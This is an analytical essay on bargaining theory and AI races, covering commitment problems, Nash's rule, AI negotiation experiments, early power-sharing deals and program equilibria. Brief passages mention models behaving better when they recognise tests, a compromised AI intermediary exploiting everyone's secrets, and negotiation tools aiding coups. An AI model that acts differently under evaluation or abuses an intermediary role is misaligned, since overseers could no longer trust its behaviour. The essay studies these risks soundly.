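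Two sides with no secrets from each other can still go to war if they can't commit to keeping the peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Suppose that in the $100 example whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth $60, and no split of the $100 gives both sides that much. Once the first attacker's chance of winning is above 70%, no peaceful bargain will hold. A rising power has a similar problem, because it can't commit to not exploiting its strength later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over AI.

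Bargaining can also fail because the stakes are indivisible, as with a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon found this reason less convincing than the others, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who allocated construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem, because a lottery can settle who gets an indivisible prize only if the loser accepts the result.

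### Dividing the gains

A range of acceptable bargains still leaves the parties to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and their fallbacks are 30 and 10. If A receives *x*, the product is

(*x* − 30)(100 − *x* − 10)

The product of the two gains is largest when *x* is 60, which leaves B with 40. Each gains 30, so the product is 900, compared with 800 for an equal split. Nash proved that maximizing this product is the only rule that wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions identically, and does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs or on the presence of options that nobody would have chosen.

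The rule gives a larger share to the side with the stronger fallback. If A raises its fallback from 30 to 50 before the talks, its share rises from 60 to 70. It also gains 5 units if it lowers B's fallback by 10. A principal who expects to bargain on these terms therefore has a reason to keep racing until the talks begin, and to build weapons that would leave the other side worse off if the talks fail.

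Like the delegation model, Nash's rule and Fearon's range take everyone's payoffs as given, so neither protects a government that trades away its claims in space and later regrets it.

### The cost of getting honest answers

Suppose A is willing to pay B to delay launching a new AI system by a year. Only A knows what the delay is worth to A, and only B knows what it would cost B. Each considers the other's figure equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the delay is worth more to A than it costs B, some payment would leave both better off. But A has a reason to understate the delay's value, and B has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

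Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a deal between one buyer and one seller whenever a deal would be worthwhile, if both take part voluntarily and no outsider subsidises them. The theorem assumes that their private values are independent and spread over overlapping ranges.

In the example with A and B, perfect bargaining would produce an average gain of 1/6. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, shows why that is not enough to keep both sides honest. To make it worthwhile for A always to tell the truth, the procedure has to give A the entire gain, and it has to give B the same amount for the same reason. Together they would need 1/3, twice what the deals produce, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

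The best possible procedure without a subsidy produces a deal only if A's value exceeds B's cost by at least 1/4. Under one such procedure, A and B each name a price, and if A's is higher they split the difference. A player with value or cost *v* then does best by naming

- (2/3)*v* + 1/12, as the buyer
- (2/3)*v* + 1/4, as the seller

If the delay is worth 0.6 to A and B would lose 0.4 from it, A offers about 0.48 and B asks for about 0.52, so they miss a deal that would have given them a combined gain of 0.2.

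This procedure has an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6, as Schottmüller (2023) points out in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*. The loss looks modest because the deals that fail are the least valuable, but they make up about 44% of all worthwhile deals. The loss can be larger with other distributions of values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains and that no higher guarantee is possible.

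The theorem does not apply if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the delay is certainly worth at least 0.6 to A and certainly costs B no more than 0.4, they can agree on 0.5. Bargaining could therefore be easier if the danger is widely understood. The losses also shrink in markets with many buyers and sellers, but a contest between two or three AI powers is close to the worst case.

Schottmüller found that parties can do better if they know less about their own interests. Suppose A learns only whether its value is above 1/3, B learns only whether its cost is below 2/3, and they trade at a price of 1/2 if both answers are yes. This scheme captures 89% of the possible gains, and a more detailed version captures 97.5%. Schottmüller also describes a procedure, designed by other economists, that can capture all of the gains by having a mediator go back and forth between the parties and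 tell each a little more at each visit.

An AI adviser could control information in this way, since it might understand a proposal's effects before its principal did. But it would have to keep its principal partly ignorant of the principal's own interests, and a corrigible AI is supposed to keep its principal informed. The method makes bargains easier by limiting the knowledge that reflection is meant to provide.

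### Tools for finding and keeping deals

In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published sketches of several AI tools that could help groups coordinate. One would speed up negotiation among many parties. It would interview between 3 and 300 people privately and in parallel, identify where they agreed, and revise its proposals until everyone could accept one.

AI delegates would negotiate for individual principals. A delegate would first ask its principal about preferences it was unsure of. It would then bargain through a neutral system, consulting its principal if something important came up, and return with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs.

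A trusted AI intermediary would hear both sides' secrets and look for a deal without passing them on. In 1904, for example, it could have examined Japan's army and told the tsar only that the odds were about even. Japan would have had to trust the AI to keep its war plan secret, and Russia would have had to trust that Japan had not fooled the AI.

For monitoring, two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. It would read one organisation's confidential records, report only the answers and how good its access had been, and then delete its copy.

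| Tool | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast negotiation** | Indivisible stakes, by finding trades across many issues | Bluffing and broken promises |
| **Delegates** | The work of comparing offers | All three causes, if the delegates only bargain faster |
| **Trusted intermediaries** | Private information | Lies about anything they cannot check |
| **Monitoring** | Inability to commit, if others can punish cheating | A first strike that leaves nobody to punish it |

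The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to an intermediary that relies only on what the parties choose to tell it. To do better, the intermediary has to examine evidence, but no document may record how much a government would mind a year's delay. Forethought's researchers acknowledged that parties would sometimes gain by lying to the intermediary. In reply to a reader, one of them suggested that real negotiators might not be able to work out when lying pays. Negotiators with superhuman advisers would be more likely to work it out.

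Monitoring also depends on proof that the auditor saw the real records, and rivals may need similar proof about each other's AI. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes early work for the British research agency ARIA on whether AI agents that distrust one another can negotiate and follow contracts.

Forethought wrote that nobody yet has the security needed for high-stakes negotiation, and expected diplomats to adopt AI negotiation tools more slowly than businesses. One reader worried that if every system relied on the same few models, a weakness in one could spoil many negotiations at once.

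Ministers would still need time to decide whether they wanted a treaty their AI delegates had drafted overnight, and a rival could set a deadline for their answer. A delegate that interviews ministers carefully could help by raising questions they have never considered. If it guesses their answers instead, the government may get a treaty that suits its old habits better than its considered views, even if the guesses are good.

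### Racing to make commitments

In Fearon's account, states fight because they cannot bind themselves. Advanced AI systems might be able to bind themselves, for example by modifying themselves or handing decisions to a successor with fixed instructions. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* examines what could happen between two such systems, called Alice and Bob.

The model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, Alice and Bob tell each other what they demand and what they will do if the talks fail. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each carries out their fallback, which may be to walk away or to fight.

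The bargaining phase starts at time T, when each side knows which single program the other has committed to. A program is a procedure that a side chooses before this phase and follows during it, and it can depend on the other side's program. For example, Alice's program might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually give in under his program, and otherwise to insist on at least half.

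Before T, each can take three kinds of action:

- commit to a program, or to some limits on which program it will use
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments
- prepare, which includes thinking

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information in Fearon's sense. It does not assume that the two sides' choices form a Nash equilibrium, or that either side predicts the other well. Conflict in this model can therefore come entirely from the power to commit.

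Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents who commit too soon can cause disasters. Agents are tempted to commit early because a purely forward-looking agent can't change a commitment that somebody else has already made, so it does the best it can given that commitment. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cravenly submissive" to the commitments they know about.

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and each can bind itself to demand 70. If neither does, they split the units equally. A fight leaves each with 10. The numbers are invented. A's payoffs are listed first.

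| | B keeps thinking | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps thinking** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A commits** | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If B sees that A has committed, B accepts 30 because fighting would leave it with 10. Whoever commits first therefore gets 70, as long as the other notices in time. If neither can see what the other is doing, A does better by committing if it thinks B is less than 50% likely to commit. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a similar example in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before discovering that the other has done the same.

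Such a clash doesn't require greed. A might bind itself to Nash's rule, which gave it 60 units in the earlier example, while B binds itself to an equal split. Both think they are being fair, but their demands add up to 110 units.

A commitment race cuts reflection short because B might commit first while A is still thinking. B will also believe A's commitment only if it would hold even after A had second thoughts, so a principal who wins the race may secure 70 units for aims that they later abandon, with no way to redirect the AI. Learning about B can also put A at a disadvantage, because B has more reason to make threats if B expects A to discover them. A principal who avoids learning about the other side is harder to threaten but also understands less.

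Agents could reduce the pressure by making only limited commitments early on. For example, A could commit to treating both sides alike and leave the details until it had thought more. A could also block incoming information until it was ready, so B would gain nothing by committing early. But DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because B might try the same thing.

The research agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focuses on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. For instance, A and B might have their AIs bargain exactly as before but replace any resulting war with a less destructive contest that gives each side the same chance of winning. They would not have to agree on what was fair. The arrangement works only if the AIs don't make bolder demands because a clash would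 be less destructive. An AI or its principal could also rule it out by making the wrong commitment first.

Corrigibility might slow this race, since a rival has less reason to fear a commitment that the principal can cancel. But the objection raised under Christiano's 2017 essay applies here too, because a promise to slow down would be just as easy to cancel.

### How well AI negotiates

AI agents can already make ordinary deals without supervision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee received a $100 budget, gave a short interview about what they wanted, and then took no further part. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

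Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

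People hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods, so governments would presumably examine the terms more closely. Still, a principal may not be able to tell from a reasonable-looking agreement that a better adviser would have got more.

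The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that an agent can follow a person's tastes accurately and still buy something the person would probably have rejected after a moment's reflection.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that Qwen models with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The choice of seller model affected the results much more than the choice of buyer model. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reached a related conclusion from 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another controlled. The agent that held the resource decided the outcome, and changing how the other framed its request made almost no difference. If this carried over to overseers, a principal worried about losing a negotiation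 would do better to choose a model that resists bad requests than one that argues well.

An AI that is strong at other tasks may not bargain well, though. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it early on but did not reliably use it to get better terms. They often gave the other side something it wanted without asking for something valuable in return. Opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

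In the house sales in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models consistently settled near $225,000, whether the buyer was desperate or had the stronger position. Under Nash's rule, the price would have changed with the fallbacks. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations between agents using prompts written by competition entrants. It concluded that classical negotiation theory is still useful but that bargaining between AIs also needs new theory. Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed, so these particular weaknesses may not last.

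Principals could instead negotiate for themselves with AI support. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants negotiating a lease with an AI landlord. Each person negotiated over 1, 3, 5 and 7 issues, both with and without a visual aid. Every issue had seven options, and neither side could see the other's payoffs. On utilities, for example, the middle option gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65, while another option gave them 100 and 35. The pair could find this higher total only by exploring the options.

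Without help, the tenants' results held steady with up to three issues to negotiate and fell sharply with more. The AI aid estimated which offers the landlord would probably accept and showed them as a heat map beside a record of progress. It prevented this drop and reduced the tenants' mental effort, without simply taking points from the landlord, but the conversations took longer.

An agreement to slow an AI race would cover far more than seven issues. The study suggests that people could stay in control of such talks if AI showed them where agreement was possible, but they would need extra time, which is already scarce in a race. The study measured success with payoffs that the researchers had assigned, whereas a minister has to work out the payoffs too.

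### Deals against everyone else

Forethought's researchers warned that the same tools could also help companies fix prices, criminal gangs coordinate, and small groups plot coups. Confidential tools are the most worrying, because an intermediary that lets two governments exchange secrets safely could do the same for two generals planning a coup. Conspirators often fail because they cannot find or trust one another, and matchmaking and monitoring tools would solve those problems.

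An agreement that is a Pareto improvement for the parties may be a disaster for people excluded from it. Three overseers with powerful AI could end their race by dividing the future among themselves. The agreement would satisfy Nash's rule, which is based only on the parties' payoffs, but everyone else would live with an irreversible choice they had no part in making.

Forethought still favoured careful development. Its researchers thought that somebody would build these tools anyway, that safe development of advanced AI might be close to impossible without some of them, and that the rest of society could use them to organise against conspirators. They were most comfortable with open tools, such as transparent group facilitation, and called for more analysis of which versions do more good than harm. A reader warned that a hostile or compromised AI inside the system would know everyone's secrets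 and could influence every deal, even if users behaved better. Faithful delegates would reduce that risk, but each principal would also have to trust the intermediary, which serves no single principal.

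## Whether to strike deals before the winner is known

Outsiders have good reason to fear early deals among a few powerful overseers, but the overseers may lose an opportunity by waiting. Christiano's 2021 essay on decoupling gives an example. Alice and Bob begin to negotiate while neither knows who will end up more powerful. They talk at a pace that suits them while the competition between them speeds up. Before they have agreed on anything, it becomes clear that Alice will be vastly more powerful than Bob. Earlier, both would gladly have promised to treat the loser with respect, but now Alice has no selfish reason to promise anything.

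Alice and Bob could avoid this by compromising quickly. But Christiano thought a precise agreement would be hard to make in a hurry, and that rushing might lead them to deliberate very differently from how they would have preferred.

### Insurance against losing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for making some deals early and compares them to home insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house.

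According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI projects start collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

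Suppose A and B each have an even chance of controlling all 100 units, and each values *x* units at √*x*, so extra units matter less to someone who already has many. The gamble is worth 5 to each, the average of √100 and √0. An equal split is worth √50, or about 7.1.

Since √25 is 5, each would accept as little as 25 units for certain instead of the gamble. Together they need 50 units, so the deal creates a gain of 50 units for them to share. If A's chance of winning is *p*, A needs 100*p*² units and B needs 100(1 − *p*)². The gain is what remains:

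200*p*(1 − *p*)

If A has a 90% chance of winning, A needs at least 81 units to accept a deal and B would accept 1, so the gain is only 18. A would refuse an equal split if its chance of winning were above about 71%.

If both value every unit equally, A needs 100*p* units and B needs 100(1 − *p*). These always add up to 100, so there is no gain to share.

In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Both sides value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The table shows the gain as a share of all resources.

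| Favourite's chance of winning | Every unit counts equally | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 0% | 10% | 37% |
| 99% | 0% | 2% | 9% |

The case for insurance therefore depends heavily on what the overseers want, which they may not yet know. Bostrom thought diminishing returns could make compromise easier than people expect. He also thought returns might diminish less in future, for example if resources could extend people's lives instead of providing entertainment that nobody has time for. A principal who wants to create as many happy lives as possible might value the hundredth galaxy as much as the first. Such a principal would gain nothing from the insurance but could still gain by avoiding a war.

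Forethought also considers bets on moral questions that nobody has answered. Suppose Ava and Ben will each have 50 units, and there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is right. Ava thinks each unit can do 100 times as much good if the theory is right as it can if the theory is wrong. Ben doesn't care either way. He promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is wrong. On average, Ben ends up with 50.4 units instead of 50, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They could let an AI they both trust decide whether the theory is right. But they have to make the bet before anyone knows the answer, and Ben may find out too late that he should have cared about it.

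### Why waiting shrinks the gain

Forethought argues that the expected gain from a power-sharing deal shrinks over time, even if one side is already well ahead. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning, and next month's news will move this to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. Under square-root values, a deal now would gain 32 units. A deal next month would gain either 9.5 or 45.5 units, an average of 27.5. The average is lower because news that makes the winner more certain reduces the gain by more than news that makes the winner less certain increases it.

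The side more likely to win may still prefer to wait, because it can expect better terms later. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, taken from the gain that would be lost by waiting.

This assumes that both sides agree on the odds and that one of them will win outright without a deal. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand 64 of the 100 units, and they will not reach an agreement. But an equal split satisfies both if neither puts its own chance above 71%.

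*Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that rivals may compete less when they learn that they are far apart in the race, but may cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. Rivals with nearly even odds may therefore run the most dangerous race and gain the most from a deal.

### Whether sharing the prize would slow the race

Sharing the prize can reduce race pressure even among rivals who don't mind risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who can each deploy a very powerful AI. Going first costs *I*, and the AI works with probability π. If it fails, both suffer the same disaster, whoever deployed it. The size of the disaster therefore makes no difference to whether a rival would rather go first or second. If the loser receives a share *S* of the prize, going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than

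*I* / [π(1 − 2*S*)]

The last column below uses this formula with invented numbers, setting *I* to 10 and π to 50%. The middle column returns to the insurance example, with even odds and square-root values, and shows how many guaranteed units each side would consider as good as the deal.

| Loser's share | Certain units as good as the deal | Prize above which going first is better |
|---|---|---|
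| 0% | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 |
| 20% | 45 | 33 |
| 40% | 49 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | None |

Guaranteeing the loser a 10% share provides more than half of the benefit of full insurance, because the first units matter most to someone who would otherwise have nothing. But it hardly reduces the temptation to deploy first. If each rival would lose 100 in a disaster, deployment would be worthwhile for the two together only if the prize were above 220. To stop either from deploying before that point, the loser's share would have to be about 45%.

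Even an equal split may not remove the incentive to go first if the rivals distrust each other's AI. Suppose A thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of working and B's only 50%, and that failure would be a disaster with a loss of 100 for each of them. A would still rather go first under an equal split, whatever the prize is worth. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". An overseer who thinks its own values are better than its rival's could feel a similar pressure.

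Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize speeds up a race among three companies. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months if arriving early improves a company's chance of winning, and 55 months if speed doesn't affect who wins. A common rule, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen it to 69 months. The companies in this model are indifferent to risk, so agreeing to split the prize equally would have the same effect as awarding it by a lottery that ignores speed, and could give them about three more years to think.

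These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces an assumed pace. The prize then accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating that share. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the share falls to 44%.

Based on the model, safety promises alone seem unlikely to slow the race. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord to leave the pace unchanged, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

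In both models, as in the earlier model of two racing states, the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. If faithful AI removed that danger, sharing the prize would not slow the overseers unless they had another reason to wait.

### Regret, outsiders and broken promises

Forethought is less concerned about the regret that every insurance deal produces than about people who later realise that the deal was unwise even given the odds at the time. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning 100 units of resources and values resources by their square root. It accepts an equal split, which is worth slightly more to it than the gamble. After ten years of reflection, A decides that every unit matters equally. By that standard, it gave up an expected 70 units in return for 50. If the odds had been even, it would have given up an expected 50 units in return for 50, so deals between evenly matched rivals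 are safer in this respect too.

People who don't understand what they own can make much worse deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people who sell their claims on the future too cheaply may be unable to earn them back if human labour has lost most of its value.

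Forethought's basic case is that early deals benefit everyone who makes them and hurt nobody else. It is hard to guarantee that nobody else is hurt when two governments divide resources that neither owns yet. People born later, and everyone in other countries, would have to live with a division they never agreed to. Without a deal, though, they might live under a single winner. Forethought thinks that even two rival systems would be better, because people could compare them and perhaps leave one for the other.

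Some readers of finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of Forethought's argument, wanted a different deal. OscarD feared that two powers sharing the universe would keep threatening each other, and preferred that they build one AI together. Michael Dickens thought that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

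Bostrom proposed that people collaborate early under a "common good principle", developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This at least includes the outsiders. But one member of the reading group for Bostrom's book expected everyone to support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and then to stop sharing.

The same problem affects any deal the winner has to honour. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that whoever wins the race will no longer have an incentive to share power. The loser may be too weak to enforce the deal, so the rivals would need some way to bind the winner in advance.

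The deal doesn't have to be certain to work, however. In the example with even odds and square-root values, if A would definitely give B half after winning, A should sign as long as it thinks B is at least 41% likely to do the same. This assumes that signing doesn't make A more likely to lose, which it might if A trusts the deal and relaxes its defences.

### Agreeing on less

Rivals could limit the damage from a bad deal by committing only a small part of what they might win. Forethought suggests that society might let people stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If overseers guaranteed each other a small share, they would get much of the insurance against losing and could leave most decisions for later. But a small share would do little to slow the race, so rivals who wanted more time to reflect would have to commit much more before they had reflected.

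They could also agree on shares and leave open how each will use its own. A and B don't have to know what they want to prefer half of everything to a coin toss for all of it. But A may later object to what B does with its half, such as running huge numbers of computer processes that can suffer, which is Wei Dai's example. Forethought suggests that deals could forbid building weapons or doing what others regard as serious wrongs. To agree on which wrongs to forbid, the parties would have to answer some of the moral questions they had hoped to postpone.

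A temporary ban requires settling fewer questions first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement against sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or without widespread approval. This would give people time to decide how to govern space before anyone had claimed much of it.

Another option is a deal that expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Forethought points out that if one side is stronger when the deal expires, it will get better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

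Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to finm, proposed that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to work out fair terms. Christiano made more specific suggestions, which he admitted were weird. Alice and Bob could isolate themselves so that neither saw who was winning until they reached an agreement. Or they could promise to divide the resources long after the competition ended, according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without seeing the result.

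A government losing a war could hardly avoid noticing. Using a prediction is more practical, but Alice and Bob would both have to trust whoever made it. They would also have to agree on the predictor early, or the winner could choose one that favoured its own side.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* thought that some agents might compensate the losers afterwards without any specific deal, like an insurer paying people whose houses had burned down even though they had never bought a policy. The commenter did not object to early power-sharing deals, provided they gave way to such generosity if it worked. Rivals can't count on that generosity, but they would give up little by including a clause that allows for it.

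### Limits on binding commitments

Early deals are useful only if the parties can't easily escape them. But the technology that makes promises binding could also let people lock in their mistakes. Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through ones that are harder to avoid. He thought the ability to lock in a mistaken view would be the main cause of the avoidable failures, and called it one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. Wei Dai thought bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the future's value.

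This is why he wanted to restrict some binding commitments, but he did not say which ones. One could allow promises to other people while restricting orders that permanently fix one's own aims. If A promises B 20% of the future, A can still change its mind about the other 80%, and B can later release A from the promise. If A orders its AI to pursue today's official ideology forever, nobody can release A, and later reflection can't change what the AI pursues.

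Escape clauses would protect people who made unwise promises. Forethought suggests that the parties could let a future AI cancel a deal if it judged that the deal was unwise when it was made. The AI would have to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, because every winner would have an incentive to call the deal a mistake. If the winner controlled that AI, the deal would give the loser no insurance.

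A government that accepted limits on its commitments while its rivals refused would be at a disadvantage in a commitment race. The governments would therefore have to agree on the limits together, before any of them had gained an advantage by committing first.

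## Agreements enforced by inspecting each other's AI

Governments that agreed on such limits would also need a way to hold each other to them. Wei Dai gave an example of what can happen without one. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nobody could enforce the result, A would invade anyway if it lost the roll. B's chance of being taken over would rise to 99%, so B has little reason to accept the deal.

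AI might help because a rival can inspect a program more directly than a president's intentions. If the rival can read the program before it makes the decision, the program can serve as the promise.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program can read the other's code before choosing its move.

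In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between waiting and acting, each player gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both act. A player who acts alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In this game, Tennenholtz's program waits if the other player's program is identical to it and acts otherwise.

If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program acts and A gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. A and B cooperate even though they play only once and don't trust each other. But two programs that always act are also in equilibrium, so inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

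Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least their "threat point" on average. A player's threat point is the most they can secure when everyone else tries to minimize their payoff, which is 1 in this game. For example, A might always wait while B tosses a coin to decide whether to wait or act. A would get 1.5 on average and B would get 3.5, but A would still do worse by switching to another program, because B's program would respond by acting. Inspection can enforce this lopsided deal as firmly as a fair one, so A and B still have to bargain over which deal to write into their programs.

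### Cooperation without identical code

Requiring identical code makes the arrangement very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the two programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though the comment doesn't affect how it runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Rival governments could exchange lists of acceptable programs, but people would have to vet every program in advance.

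Another option is for each program to run the other and respond to what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs of this kind, which treat two rivals alike if they behave alike. The difficulty is that A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on for ever. Oesterheld had earlier solved this by adding a little chance. For example, each program might wait 5% of the time without running the other, and otherwise run the other and copy its move. The chain then ends after about 20 steps on average, with a program that waits, and all the others copy that move. A rival that always acts gets only 1.15 on average, because the program it faces waits only 5% of the time.

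Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. In the game above, cooperating means waiting and defecting means acting. FairBot can't be exploited as long as its logic proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. They cooperate, for the following reason:

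1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
2. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof about each of them. So if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true.
3. The programs' logic can itself prove step 2 from their code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any statement for which a system can prove "if this is provable, it is true". The system can then prove the statement itself.
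5. "Both cooperate" is therefore provable. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

The argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because the programs search for proofs of cooperation and defect only when they find none. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same derivation in arguing that two FairBots are in equilibrium. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic.

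FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone, so it misses the extra point it could get by exploiting them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get that point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, using a slightly stronger logic, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
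|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz's program** | Exploits it | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **PrudentBot** | Exploits it | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

An overseer whose AI waits unconditionally would therefore do badly against PrudentBot. It is safer to promise restraint only to those who return it.

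A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that checks every proof up to some length also cooperates with itself, if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* develops the mathematics for such bounded programs. These results show that cooperation is possible in principle, but checking every proof up to the limit would take far too long in practice.

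### Why trained networks do not fit

A few lines of code determine what FairBot will do. A modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the system performs well. People who have the weights can run the system, but they can't prove by reading them that it will keep a treaty.

Inspectors can test it instead, as the simulating programs do. But if an AI would break the agreement in one situation out of 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests would have only about a 10% chance of including such a situation. The situations that matter most, such as a chance to win the race outright, are also hard to stage convincingly. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common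 limits" for training, but*).

A government could also show inspectors a peaceful model and deploy another. Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem because all the programs run on a shared computer. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests starting with the simple case of proving exactly which code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. For example, a trusted chip could compute a short fingerprint of the weights in use, which would change if anyone altered a single number. Inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the model they had tested, but this check would not cover computers in other buildings.

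Inspection can also reveal too much. A rival with the weights could copy the AI or search for inputs that fool it. Even a summary can tell rivals something useful. When OpenAI published figures on how its models had improved, Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

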